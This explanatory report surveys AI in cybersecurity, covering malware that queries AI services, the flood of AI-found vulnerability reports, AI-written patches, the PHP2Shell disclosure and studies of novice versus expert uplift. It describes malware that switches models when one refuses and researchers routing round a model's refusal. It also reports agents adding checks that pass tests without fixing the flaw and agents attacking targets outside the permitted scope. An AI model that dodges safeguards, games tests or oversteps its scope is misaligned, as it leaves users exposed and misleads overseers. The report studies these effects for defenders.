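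A scanner can't find a signature for the download code in HONESTCUE's file because the code isn't there yet. The model may also write it differently each time, and the malware never saves it to disk. But the file does contain the request for that code. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a Cisco Talos toolkit that searches for such requests, as well as AI services' web addresses and access keys. It works from information that other systems have already extracted, so nobody has to download or run the malware. Plenty of legitimate programs contact AI services, so CAIRN also looks for combinations of traces that suggest an attack.

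HONESTCUE can be quick to understand because its request describes the missing code in plain English. But an analyst may never see the exact code that ran on a victim's computer unless someone captured it at the time. Running the malware again might produce different code, or none if Google has shut down the attacker's account.

Other malware is harder to investigate or shut down. PROMPTSPY, which runs on Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. A separate part of the program supplies its goal, so an analyst can't learn everything the malware might do from the main request alone. Its operators can also replace its Gemini keys remotely. According to Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude*, another program uses Claude to rank victims' assets by value, and can switch models if one refuses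 or skip the AI step entirely.

### Twelve samples out of 405

Malware with AI features still seems to be rare in real attacks. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), a study for the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers running the company's protection software. The rest, about 97%, existed only on VirusTotal and in sandboxes, which are isolated systems where researchers run suspicious files. Most were experiments, security tests or researchers' submissions.

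McBroom also reports that the company's products blocked every sample that would otherwise have reached a customer, using the same methods that stop ordinary malware. This makes sense for tools that monitor behaviour, because a program that steals documents has to open and send them whether a person or an AI wrote its code. But McBroom's statement that AI changes how malware is written, not how it runs, doesn't fit HONESTCUE, which gets part of its code during the attack.

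The perfect blocking record covers only samples that the company knew about. An attack that its products missed might never have entered the collection. The company also had to recognise some connection to AI to include a sample, and an attacker who writes malware with a model can remove the comments and other traces before releasing the malware.

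## Checking, reporting and fixing what AI finds

Malware analysts can often act on a finding as soon as they trust it, by blocking the file. Vulnerability researchers usually have to wait for the software's maker to confirm and fix the flaw, and then for everyone who runs the software to install the update. AI has sped up the search for flaws far more than these later steps, so software makers and users now have a growing backlog of flaws to deal with.

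### A faster search and a longer queue

In a hypothetical example, a team spends 40 days finding a flaw and 60 days confirming it, reporting it and releasing a fix. If an AI agent makes the search ten times faster, the search takes 4 days but the rest still takes 60. The whole job drops from 100 days to 64, which is only about 1.56 times faster. Even an instant search would leave 60 days of work, a speed-up of about 1.67 times.

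The team could instead use the time it saves to look for more flaws, which creates a backlog of reports. In a second invented example, a project receives 50 valid reports a week and fixes 20. Its backlog grows by 30 a week and reaches 300 after ten weeks. If the project takes reports in order, one that arrives then will wait 15 weeks. An AI tool that doubles fixes to 40 a week slows the backlog's growth to 10 a week.

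Sensible projects fix the worst flaws first, but someone has to read each report to know how bad the flaw is, and incorrect reports take time to read too.

### More reports, many of them good

In February 2026, FIRST, an association of security response teams, forecast about 60,000 new CVEs for the year, up from almost 50,000 in 2025, according to *Vulnpocalypse Now?* (Parsons, 2026). *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security firm VulnCheck, counted 93,450 by 9 November. Clubic, a French technology site, put the total above 100,000 by mid-November. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year.

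Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress websites, pays researchers for reporting flaws in WordPress software. *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (Wordfence, 2026) reports that the share of submissions involving AI rose from 16% in the first full week of tracking, in late 2025, to about 66% by spring 2026. Researchers report their own AI use, but they have little reason to lie because Wordfence pays the same either way.

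Wordfence's total volume also rose by 453% from October 2025, to about five and a half times its earlier level. If people working without AI sent a third of those reports, they alone sent nearly twice as many as Wordfence used to receive in total. Either some researchers don't mention their AI use, or something besides AI is also increasing the number of reports. Parsons, an executive at the bug-bounty platform Intigriti, says the growth there comes partly from having more researchers and customers.

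Small projects have seen even sharper increases. rclone, a free program for copying files to cloud storage, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years, then over 40 in a single month of 2026. Its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, finds something worth looking at in about 75% of them, according to Willison (2026), a programmer whose blog follows AI security research. That share is too high for a maintainer to reasonably ignore the reports. Craig-Wood already uses AI to sort them and draft fixes, but the work still takes a huge amount of time.

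### 217 fixes, or 629

The most detailed public record of this queue comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos models. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix what they find in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out, so outsiders can measure only the open-source part. For that part, Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard, which gave these counts on 2 November:

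| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |
| Answered by the maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic's ledger of individual findings lists only 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, calls this "a staggering failure".

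Anthropic counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. That is about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported. VulnCheck's fix rate of 0.6% comes from dividing 217 by all 37,966 candidates, which include every distinct crash or suspected flaw. Most candidates have never reached a maintainer who could fix them. The 217 is also too low, because Cornelißen found that the ledger gives only 217 of the 629 fixed flaws the status "fixed".

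That is twice the rate in May, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has tripled since then to nearly 4,500. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list. By November, Anthropic had reported about 3,500 more flaws and knew of 530 more patches.

Anthropic says the slowest step is human review. It pays six outside firms to reproduce its findings and write reports, but still has confirmed flaws that nobody has had time to report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says people had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate flaws by October. By May, several maintainers had also asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches, according to longform.social.

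Anthropic also warns that the patch count lags behind the work. The warning seems fair, since the ledger grew from 2,736 entries in early September to 7,349 in early November, and many of the reports were probably only weeks old.

VulnCheck's argument about duplicates is weaker. Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 over those two months, which VulnCheck attributes to other people finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports sat waiting. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that describes the same bug as another Anthropic finding. Anthropic lists findings that repeat an already known issue as withdrawn. The duplicates are still bad for maintainers, because Anthropic sent many of them out before noticing the repetition.

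### Real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, confirmed a much smaller share. Anthropic sent them 45 reports, and by early November they had published 34 and assessed 25 of those. They judged that 19 of the 25 (76%) weren't vulnerabilities and that the other six were minor ones.

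The two rates measure different things. Anthropic's rate covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms checked, and it counts real bugs that a maintainer declines to fix. VulnCheck attributes the curl reports to OSS Scanner, the free Anthropic service that also scanned radare2. Projects that sign up get reports that no human has reviewed, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026).

pancake had spotted no false positives in the radare2 reports. curl may simply have had fewer flaws left to find. The maintainers may also have been answering different questions. Besides checking that a memory error is real, a maintainer has to ask whether an attacker could cause it and what they would gain. If a program crashes only when its own user edits a settings file badly, it has a bug but probably not a vulnerability.

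Maintainers also disagree with Claude about severity. In one analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The professional reviewers Anthropic hired in the spring had mostly agreed with Claude. Those reviewers were paid to assess flaws, whereas maintainers know how people use the code and have to fix it.

### What maintainers now ask for

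Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues. Attackers can read these reports, but the maintainers no longer have to handle the flaws in secret, and anyone can help fix them.

The security team for PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, still takes reports privately but asks for more evidence. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that reporters should reproduce the problem on a PHP build and send the smallest script that triggers it. They should also say what an attacker would control and gain. This determines the severity, but reporters often leave it out. The team accepts AI-written reports that meet the same requirements.

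Between July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that described no vulnerability, repeated another report or couldn't be reproduced. Daubois writes that ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. If all 121 cases took equally long, the team spent about seven-eighths of that time on the 106 closed reports, though some of them led to other improvements.

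Triage teams now use AI as well. PHP's team has access to Daybreak Red, a restricted OpenAI tool that follows a proof of concept through the code and checks whether the claimed impact is real. It also spots reports that share a cause. A person still tries to reproduce each problem and makes the decision. Wordfence has its own triage agents. At Intigriti, Parsons sees AI improving the language of reports but also producing more out-of-scope submissions, which concern things the customer never asked anyone to test.

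Some of the delay comes after the fix. GitHub assigns CVE numbers for many open-source projects, which used to take two or three days. By August 2026 it took three to four weeks, so rclone's maintainer was publishing security updates with "CVE-PENDING" in place of the number. Administrators whose tools look for CVE numbers could easily miss these updates.

This can also delay new software for ordinary users. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, usually has a new version in September, but in 2026 version 19 came out two months later than usual. Willison attributes the delay mainly to flaws that people had reported with AI's help.

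Anthropic recommends OSS Scanner for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Those that can't keep up probably need more help fixing flaws than finding them.

### A patch that passes its tests

To write a fix, an agent can start by turning the proof of concept into an automated test that fails on the current code. It then changes the code, rebuilds the program, and runs the new test along with the project's existing ones. If a test fails, the agent reads the error and tries again.

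When all the tests pass, the agent knows that one bad input no longer works and that the behaviour covered by the old tests hasn't changed. Suppose the picture frame can also restore captions from a backup, using a third unchecked copy that nobody has reported. All three of these invented patches would pass:

| Patch | Does it fix the flaw? |
|---|---|
| Reject long captions in the editing code | No, a long caption in a backup still overflows |
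| Cut every caption to 100 bytes before copying it | Yes, but owners lose part of their longer captions |
| Send all three routes through one copy function that checks the length | Yes |

The old tests use only short captions, so they don't catch the second patch, and the new test doesn't catch the first because it sends only a caption edit. An agent that keeps working until the tests pass can stop without checking further.

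Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, complicated vulnerabilities in real software. They varied the instructions and how much information the models had about the flaw. In some runs a model had one attempt, in others it could revise its patch after a validator checked it, and in others it could explore freely. A patch counted as a success only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did.

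Both models had low success rates at fixing vulnerabilities. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added checks that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause. Some patches also subtly changed how the program behaved. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, or to add or hide flaws, than to fix known ones.

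That conclusion may be too broad, because the six flaws were unusually hard and stronger models have come out since. A missing length check in a single function is much easier to repair. But the problem with the tests remains, because a stronger model can also stop as soon as they pass.

One precaution is to have different people write the test and the fix. Willison and Alex Garcia did this in September 2026 after using three models to audit Datasette, a tool for publishing data. For most of the flaws, one of them wrote tests that exposed the problem and the other wrote the fix, each using a coding agent running a different model. The person who wrote the fix therefore didn't choose the tests it had to pass, although both people could still have missed another route to the same flaw. Fixing and reviewing took almost a week.

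A good test of a security patch resembles an attack, which causes problems with AI safeguards. In June 2026, researchers gave Claude Fable 5 code with known flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. Willison reports that this led to export controls on the model. The security expert Kate Moussouris objected that defenders need this cycle of finding, fixing and testing.

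### The secret that PHP couldn't keep

Quarkslab, the company whose agents later searched FreeRDP, audited PHP in 2024. While fixing one of the issues it reported, a PHP developer noticed signs of a deeper problem. PHP limits how much memory each web request can use. If a request hit that limit while PHP was building some internal data, PHP could leave the data unfinished and later treat it as complete, which corrupts memory. The developers suspected that an attacker might be able to exploit this, but nobody had found a way.

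The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that the security team then drafted several fixes. Depending on the approach, a fix could break existing programs, give attackers a new way to make servers unavailable, or require changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work kept stopping and restarting for months. The Foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

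On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began using AI to audit PHP under an OpenAI programme for open-source projects. On 11 August, it reported that an attacker could run code on a PHP server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Wiz, another security company, found its own attack on 19 August with the help of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, and by 21 August had confirmed that it worked against the website software Drupal and WordPress.

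The Foundation immediately made fixing the problem its top security priority. The developers had known about the root cause for two years, so AI mainly contributed proof that it was dangerous. Three teams had also found the problem within nine days of one another, which suggests that an attacker with similar tools could have found it too.

Calif took at most 12 days to find its attack, and the patch came out 71 days after Calif reported it. Finding the attack instantly would have shortened the total time by at most about a seventh.

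The repair was slow because the faulty code handles memory and errors for nearly every request. The maintainers also had to fix a second flaw, which let PHP keep pointing to an earlier request's memory after a fatal error, so that a later request could use that memory. Communication also seems to have been slow. According to Wiz's timeline, PHP's maintainers didn't acknowledge Wiz's report until 21 September, four weeks after it was sent.

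The people involved had agreed to an embargo, which means keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready for everyone. Secrecy matters a lot for PHP because its fixes reach servers more slowly than browser updates reach users, as the Foundation's Volker Dusch discussed in an interview (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). The patches were due on 22 October at 14:00 UTC, but the embargo broke two days early.

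| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers spread online, with a wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2 |
| 19:30 | PHP announces the coming updates and moves the release forward by a day |
| About 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |

The PHP Foundation says a company called Chainguard broke the embargo (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). The leaked CVE numbers came without technical details. Calif's video revealed a few details, and copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it. The Foundation believes this helped other people build proofs of concept sooner.

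Even a small hint can lead attackers to a flaw. Earlier in 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the OCaml programming language, shared a security patch for public discussion. About ten minutes later, someone was probing a website for the flaw. Willison notes that embargoes are hard to reconcile with attackers who move this fast.

Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers leaked and four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The leak doesn't explain this first attack, so the attacker may have found the flaws independently or heard about them from someone inside the embargo. Waiting until 22 October would have left servers exposed to at least one person who already knew about the flaws.

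After the release, website operators had to update their own servers. InfoQ describes operators who spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass attacks began shortly after the patches came out and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. (PHP2Shell is the researchers' name for the two flaws.) Even so, a wave of website break-ins was largely averted, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), written at the end of October.

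By then, PHP's developers already had another urgent flaw to fix. Someone had publicly disclosed it two days after the October patches, and it let attackers run code on PHP servers. The fix had to wait for the next security release, which *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) previewed on 19 November. PHP patched seven critical flaws that day, and one of the problems it corrected was its own incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

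## Whether novices or experts gain more

Professional researchers found the PHP flaws with AI's help, and beginners can now use much the same tools. People in the field disagree about who gains more from them. Some think beginners do, because a model supplies the skill they lack. Others think experts do, because a model does the labour but someone still has to choose the direction and catch the mistakes.

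Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, argues for the first view, that novices gain more. Breaking into systems took skill in 1998, when seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. "Script kiddies", who run attack tools that other people wrote, can do damage with much less skill, and AI is widening the gap between what attackers know and what they can do. Schneier worries because people who spend years learning a trade usually pick up its ethics too. But he also grants that skilled attackers get better results from models, which is most of what the second view claims.

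People disagree partly because they measure gains differently. Suppose AI helps a beginner go from finding one flaw a year to four, and an expert from 20 to 40. The beginner has the larger proportional gain, but the expert finds 20 more flaws a year while the beginner finds three more. The beginner's gain matters more to someone worried about how many people could carry out an attack, while the expert's probably matters more to a maintainer with a queue of reports.

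### 157 people and three attack chains

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to test this in a randomised trial, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, attacking operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. The challenges included three attack chains, each a series of steps that made up a complete attack.

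AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for participants with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for the technical group, but those differences weren't significant either.

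The evidence leans slightly towards novices gaining more. If the two skill groups were the same size and everyone tried the easiest chain, each comparison involved about 39 people with AI and 39 without. An 18-point gain would then mean about seven more people finishing, and a 5-point gain about two.

The harder chains can't show whether novices or experts gained more, because almost nobody completed them, with or without AI.

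Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. A beginner who doesn't know which tool lists the computers on a network may give up within minutes, but a chatbot can easily name one. Technical participants would have needed less help with these early questions.

Refusals may have hidden some of AI's benefit. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

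A smaller experiment found a clearer gain. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues gave 38 novices eight attack tasks divided into steps. Over 101 attempts, people with AI-written code got an average of 0.88 steps further than people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A separate analysis that compared the eight tasks didn't reach significance. Counting steps also picks up improvements that a completion rate misses, such as a novice reaching the fourth of six steps instead of the third. The weaker participants closed nearly half of the gap to the best ones, but the experiment included no experts to compare them with.

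### The same challenges without the participants

RAND then gave its challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, including the ones that had defeated nearly everyone in the trial, for a total of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when processes got stuck.

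These results don't contradict the trial, which measured how much a chatbot helped a person who read its answers, typed commands and reported back. In the retest, the agent typed its own commands and read the results itself. The retest also used newer models, so the two RAND studies alone can't show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from removing the person.

Tang, Janis and colleagues come closer to separating the two in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026). They ran a 24-hour university capture-the-flag contest with 17 new challenges and gave 41 of the participants a chat assistant with a choice of Claude models. They also ran autonomous agents with the same models on the same challenges. The best agent, using Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points for under $100, enough for second place among the human teams. With Opus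 4.1, one of the models that RAND's participants had used, the same agent scored 4,300 and would have come fifth.

The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the best score from 12 combinations of agent and model was 4,900. Even so, older models could do far more than most people got out of them. This was only true up to a point, as the agent's score dropped to 1,100 with the weaker Haiku 3.5.

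The chat logs suggest that people got less because they mostly carried text between the model and the computer. Participants had said beforehand that they preferred to understand a command before running it, but they typically sent back the output 23 seconds after receiving the command and rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands. Beginners also often left out details that the model needed, whereas an agent sees error messages directly.

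Some of the weakest teams kept asking the assistant to solve the whole challenge again, which Tang and colleagues call "answer shopping". This worked 13% of the time, about half the overall success rate for novices. One participant with no background in any of the subjects instead asked the assistant to explain things, used the answers in later requests, and finished second among participants with no experience.

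The title of RAND's second study goes a little beyond its evidence, because no novices took part. The conclusion is plausible, since anyone who can install Claude Code could type similar prompts. But in a real attack, a novice would also have to choose a target and deal with people trying to stop them. RAND's targets had no active defenders, which Sperisen and colleagues say future tests should include. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money.

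### 120 teams that chose to use AI

The largest comparison seems to show that experts gain more from AI. In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that worked without AI.

| | All teams | Top 5% of teams |
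|---|---|---|
| Solve rate of AI teams compared with human-only teams | 3.2 times as high | 1.69 times as high |
| Speed of AI teams compared with human-only teams | 1.4 times as fast | 4.1 times as fast |

The speed figures cover only teams that solved a challenge. Hack The Box calculated the 4.1 figure from the median time teams took to solve each challenge, although IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes it as extra output. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, so the elite AI teams were faster but did not necessarily solve more.

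A team that already solves everything can only finish sooner with AI, so experts' shrinking advantage in solve rates doesn't show that they gain little from it.

IT Brief New Zealand reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Sources disagree about the typical AI team. Hack The Box reports a 43% speed advantage for AI teams across all solving teams, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were marginally slower on average. Both could be right if a few very slow AI teams lowered the average speed but not the median.

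The teams also chose whether to compete with AI, so the comparison doesn't measure what AI added. A team that connects an agent to a contest platform probably has more technical skill and motivation than one that signs up out of curiosity. More than half of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge solved none. Counting only teams that solved at least one, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human-only teams 16%, so the AI teams' advantage falls from 3.2 times to about 1.7 times.

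Hack The Box's calculation of the 3.2 also gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. For each challenge, it divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams', then averaged the ratios. If 50% of AI teams and 40% of human teams solve one challenge, and 5% and 1% solve another, the ratios are 1.25 and 5. They average about 3.1, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is only about a third higher.

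The result for elite teams may depend on very few of them. If Hack The Box ranked the two groups separately, the top 5% of the AI teams contained six teams.

Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training, and its report recommends spending more on training at every level. The company has an interest in concluding that AI works best for trained people, though that doesn't make its numbers wrong. *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, the company's later brief on its 2026 contest, is more careful. It reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had registered AI agents, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents made those teams better. Good teams may be quicker to try new tools.

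### A reporter and a professional

*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, November 2026) describes how Otto found a vulnerability in six hours with two free AI models. Otto covers cybersecurity for the news site CyberScoop but has no coding experience. Otto followed a suggestion from Google's Gemini to look at WordPress plugins that manage files, and chose one with more than 40,000 installations. The flaw could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes to the site. A third party confirmed the flaw within 24 hours of the report, and it received a CVE number.

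This is one case, and a reporter who found nothing in six hours would probably not have written about it. Otto also knew enough about the industry to pick a sensible kind of target and report the flaw properly. Still, the first view predicts this kind of success, and nothing in RAND's trial rules it out.

By comparison, Kues (2026), a professional, describes using $25 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in July to find a WordPress flaw that lets an attacker run code on the server, in *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE*. Brokers who buy exploits pay far more for flaws of that kind than for one that depends on tricking an administrator. The two researchers used different models on different targets, so expertise alone can't explain the gap between their results. Still, people who say they found a vulnerability with AI may have achieved very different things.

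Evidence about real attackers is harder to get. Anthropic studied 832 accounts to learn how attackers use AI, and found that an attacker's technical sophistication and range of techniques have become less reliable signs of how dangerous they are. This is consistent with agents supplying skills that attackers lack. However, Anthropic can only study the misuse it detects, and experts may be better at avoiding detection.

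### Difficulty and the ability to check

Much of the conflict between these studies goes away once the difficulty of the task is taken into account. The table shows invented success rates for a novice and an expert using the same AI tool:

| Task | Novice alone | Novice with AI | Expert alone | Expert with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Medium | 0% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
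| Hard | 0% | 0% | 5% | 20% |

A study that used only the easy task would find that novices gain 60 points and experts 5, while one that used only the medium task would find that experts gain three times as much as novices. The results for RAND's easiest chain resemble those for the easy task, as do those of the reverse-engineering experiment in which novices' rate of understanding rose sharply and experts' barely changed.

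When agents improve, every task moves up the table, as RAND's harder chains did. Once an agent can do the whole job, a novice and an expert get nearly the same result, so the novice has gained more. Experts keep an advantage on work the agent can't yet finish without direction.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They matched 40 testers in 20 pairs, mainly by experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other had no AI. Everyone had eight hours, and the researchers scored each confirmed finding by its severity.

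| | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | |
| Found weaknesses inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested targets outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The agent running by itself beat the average score of the people who used it, but only by collecting findings at the edge of the network, and it never got inside. Yu and colleagues ran the agent alone only once, so another run might have got further. The testers intervened most often in the later stages of an attack, after they had gained some access, and nearly half of all their interventions told the agent what to do next.

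The highest score went to someone working without AI. That could mean the strongest testers have little to gain, or that this person would have scored higher with an agent. The experiment can't distinguish the two because nobody worked both with and without AI.

The last row of the table concerns judgement more than technical skill. A penetration tester has permission to attack only certain computers, and an agent that loses track of which ones can cause real trouble for its user. People with AI tried to test something outside the permitted scope 505 times, compared with eight times for people without it. Four people made most of the 505 attempts. Excluding those four and their partners, 11 of 16 AI users still went out of scope at least once.

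How much expertise matters also depends on how easily someone can check the agent's output. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the goal is to find hidden text, and the contest platform accepts or rejects each submission, so a novice can keep trying without understanding why an attempt failed. A sanitizer makes memory errors nearly as easy to check, but a novice has no comparable tool for checking a suspected login flaw. Otto had a third party to check the flaw, so the article shows that a beginner can find a real flaw but doesn't establish whether beginners can reliably recognise one.

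Even a self-checking contest can expose people who don't look at what their agents are doing. Carnegie Mellon University runs picoCTF, a large online contest used mainly for teaching. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes participants in the 2026 contest whose agents found fake answers on outside websites and submitted them. Some then asked the organisers to get the websites taken down.

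"Novice" means different things in different studies. The self-described novices in the reverse-engineering experiment had two years' experience on average. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a single novice, who co-wrote the paper. She had never done penetration testing but had about six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems. An agent gave her a useful overview and a place to start, but also raised problems of trust and dependence. Someone with her background can spot a nonsensical command more easily than a person who has never used a terminal.

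### Learning the work that agents now do

Novices usually learn on routine work. Hack The Box warns that if agents take over the easier tasks, juniors may never develop the judgement that senior staff need, a problem it calls the "Missing Middle". So far this is a prediction, and Hack The Box has a commercial interest in it because it sells security training.

Six years of picoCTF records show beginners achieving much more. Nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge in 2026, compared with 20% to 26% in most earlier years. The median time until somebody solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to five minutes in 2026. The top 50 teams all solved every challenge, so only their finishing times separated them. Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most likely explanation, although they couldn't observe who used it.

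Returning participants became less likely to improve their ranking after AI tools spread, which is consistent with people learning less but isn't good evidence that they did. Before AI tools were widely available, 84% of returning participants improved their ranking relative to the field the second time they competed, compared with 41% after 2023. But someone can learn a great deal and still fall in the rankings if AI has raised everybody else's scores. The 84% figure also comes only from people who competed in 2021 and again in 2022, when the contest had an unusual set of challenges.

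Experiments outside security measure learning more directly, by testing people after taking the AI away. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several, with conflicting results. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz, without saving a significant amount of time. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised 211 participants' later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and that most of that gain remained a week later.

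The way people used the AI may explain the difference. In Contractor and Reyes's study, the benefit went mainly to people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, later performance suffered mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, though, and people who ask for explanations might learn more anyway.

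*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar split among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth for most users, but not for those who had qualified for elite student contests. If the same happens in security, AI could make beginners' work look more alike even as the differences in their abilities grow.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people performed better with AI than they did afterwards without it. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, but either way their assisted results were a poor guide to what they could do alone, which a manager could easily miss.

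None of these studies followed junior security staff for several years, as a test of the warning about a missing middle would require. Experienced reverse engineers presumably learned many telltale patterns by reading a lot of ordinary code. A junior who asks an agent why the picture frame's code for copying captions is dangerous might learn to spot the next such flaw, but probably won't if they ask only whether the software is safe.

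## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Criminals and spies can use much the same AI models as defenders, and they have quickly put them to use. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers using AI to save time scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware. By November, the group had found a system that read security patches, wrote exploits for the flaws they fixed, and attacked websites by itself.

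### A severity score that nobody had assigned

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. Criminals had teamed up to attack many organisations at once through a popular open-source tool for administering computers from a web browser. Their script bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check (such as a code from a phone) that follows the password, but they would still have needed working login details for each system.

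The script exploited a logic flaw. A developer had hard-coded an assumption about what to trust, and it contradicted the rule that every login needs a second check.

Google has "high confidence" that a model helped the criminals find the flaw and build the exploit. The script was full of comments that explained the code as if to a student, and it had detailed help menus, textbook formatting and a made-up severity score. An undisclosed flaw has no official score, and a criminal has little reason to invent one. Google doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini.

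These traces are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. A person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code, and the script would look the same. Google adds that models are good at spotting contradictions between a developer's intent and the code, which makes AI discovery plausible, but people were finding logic flaws long before they had models.

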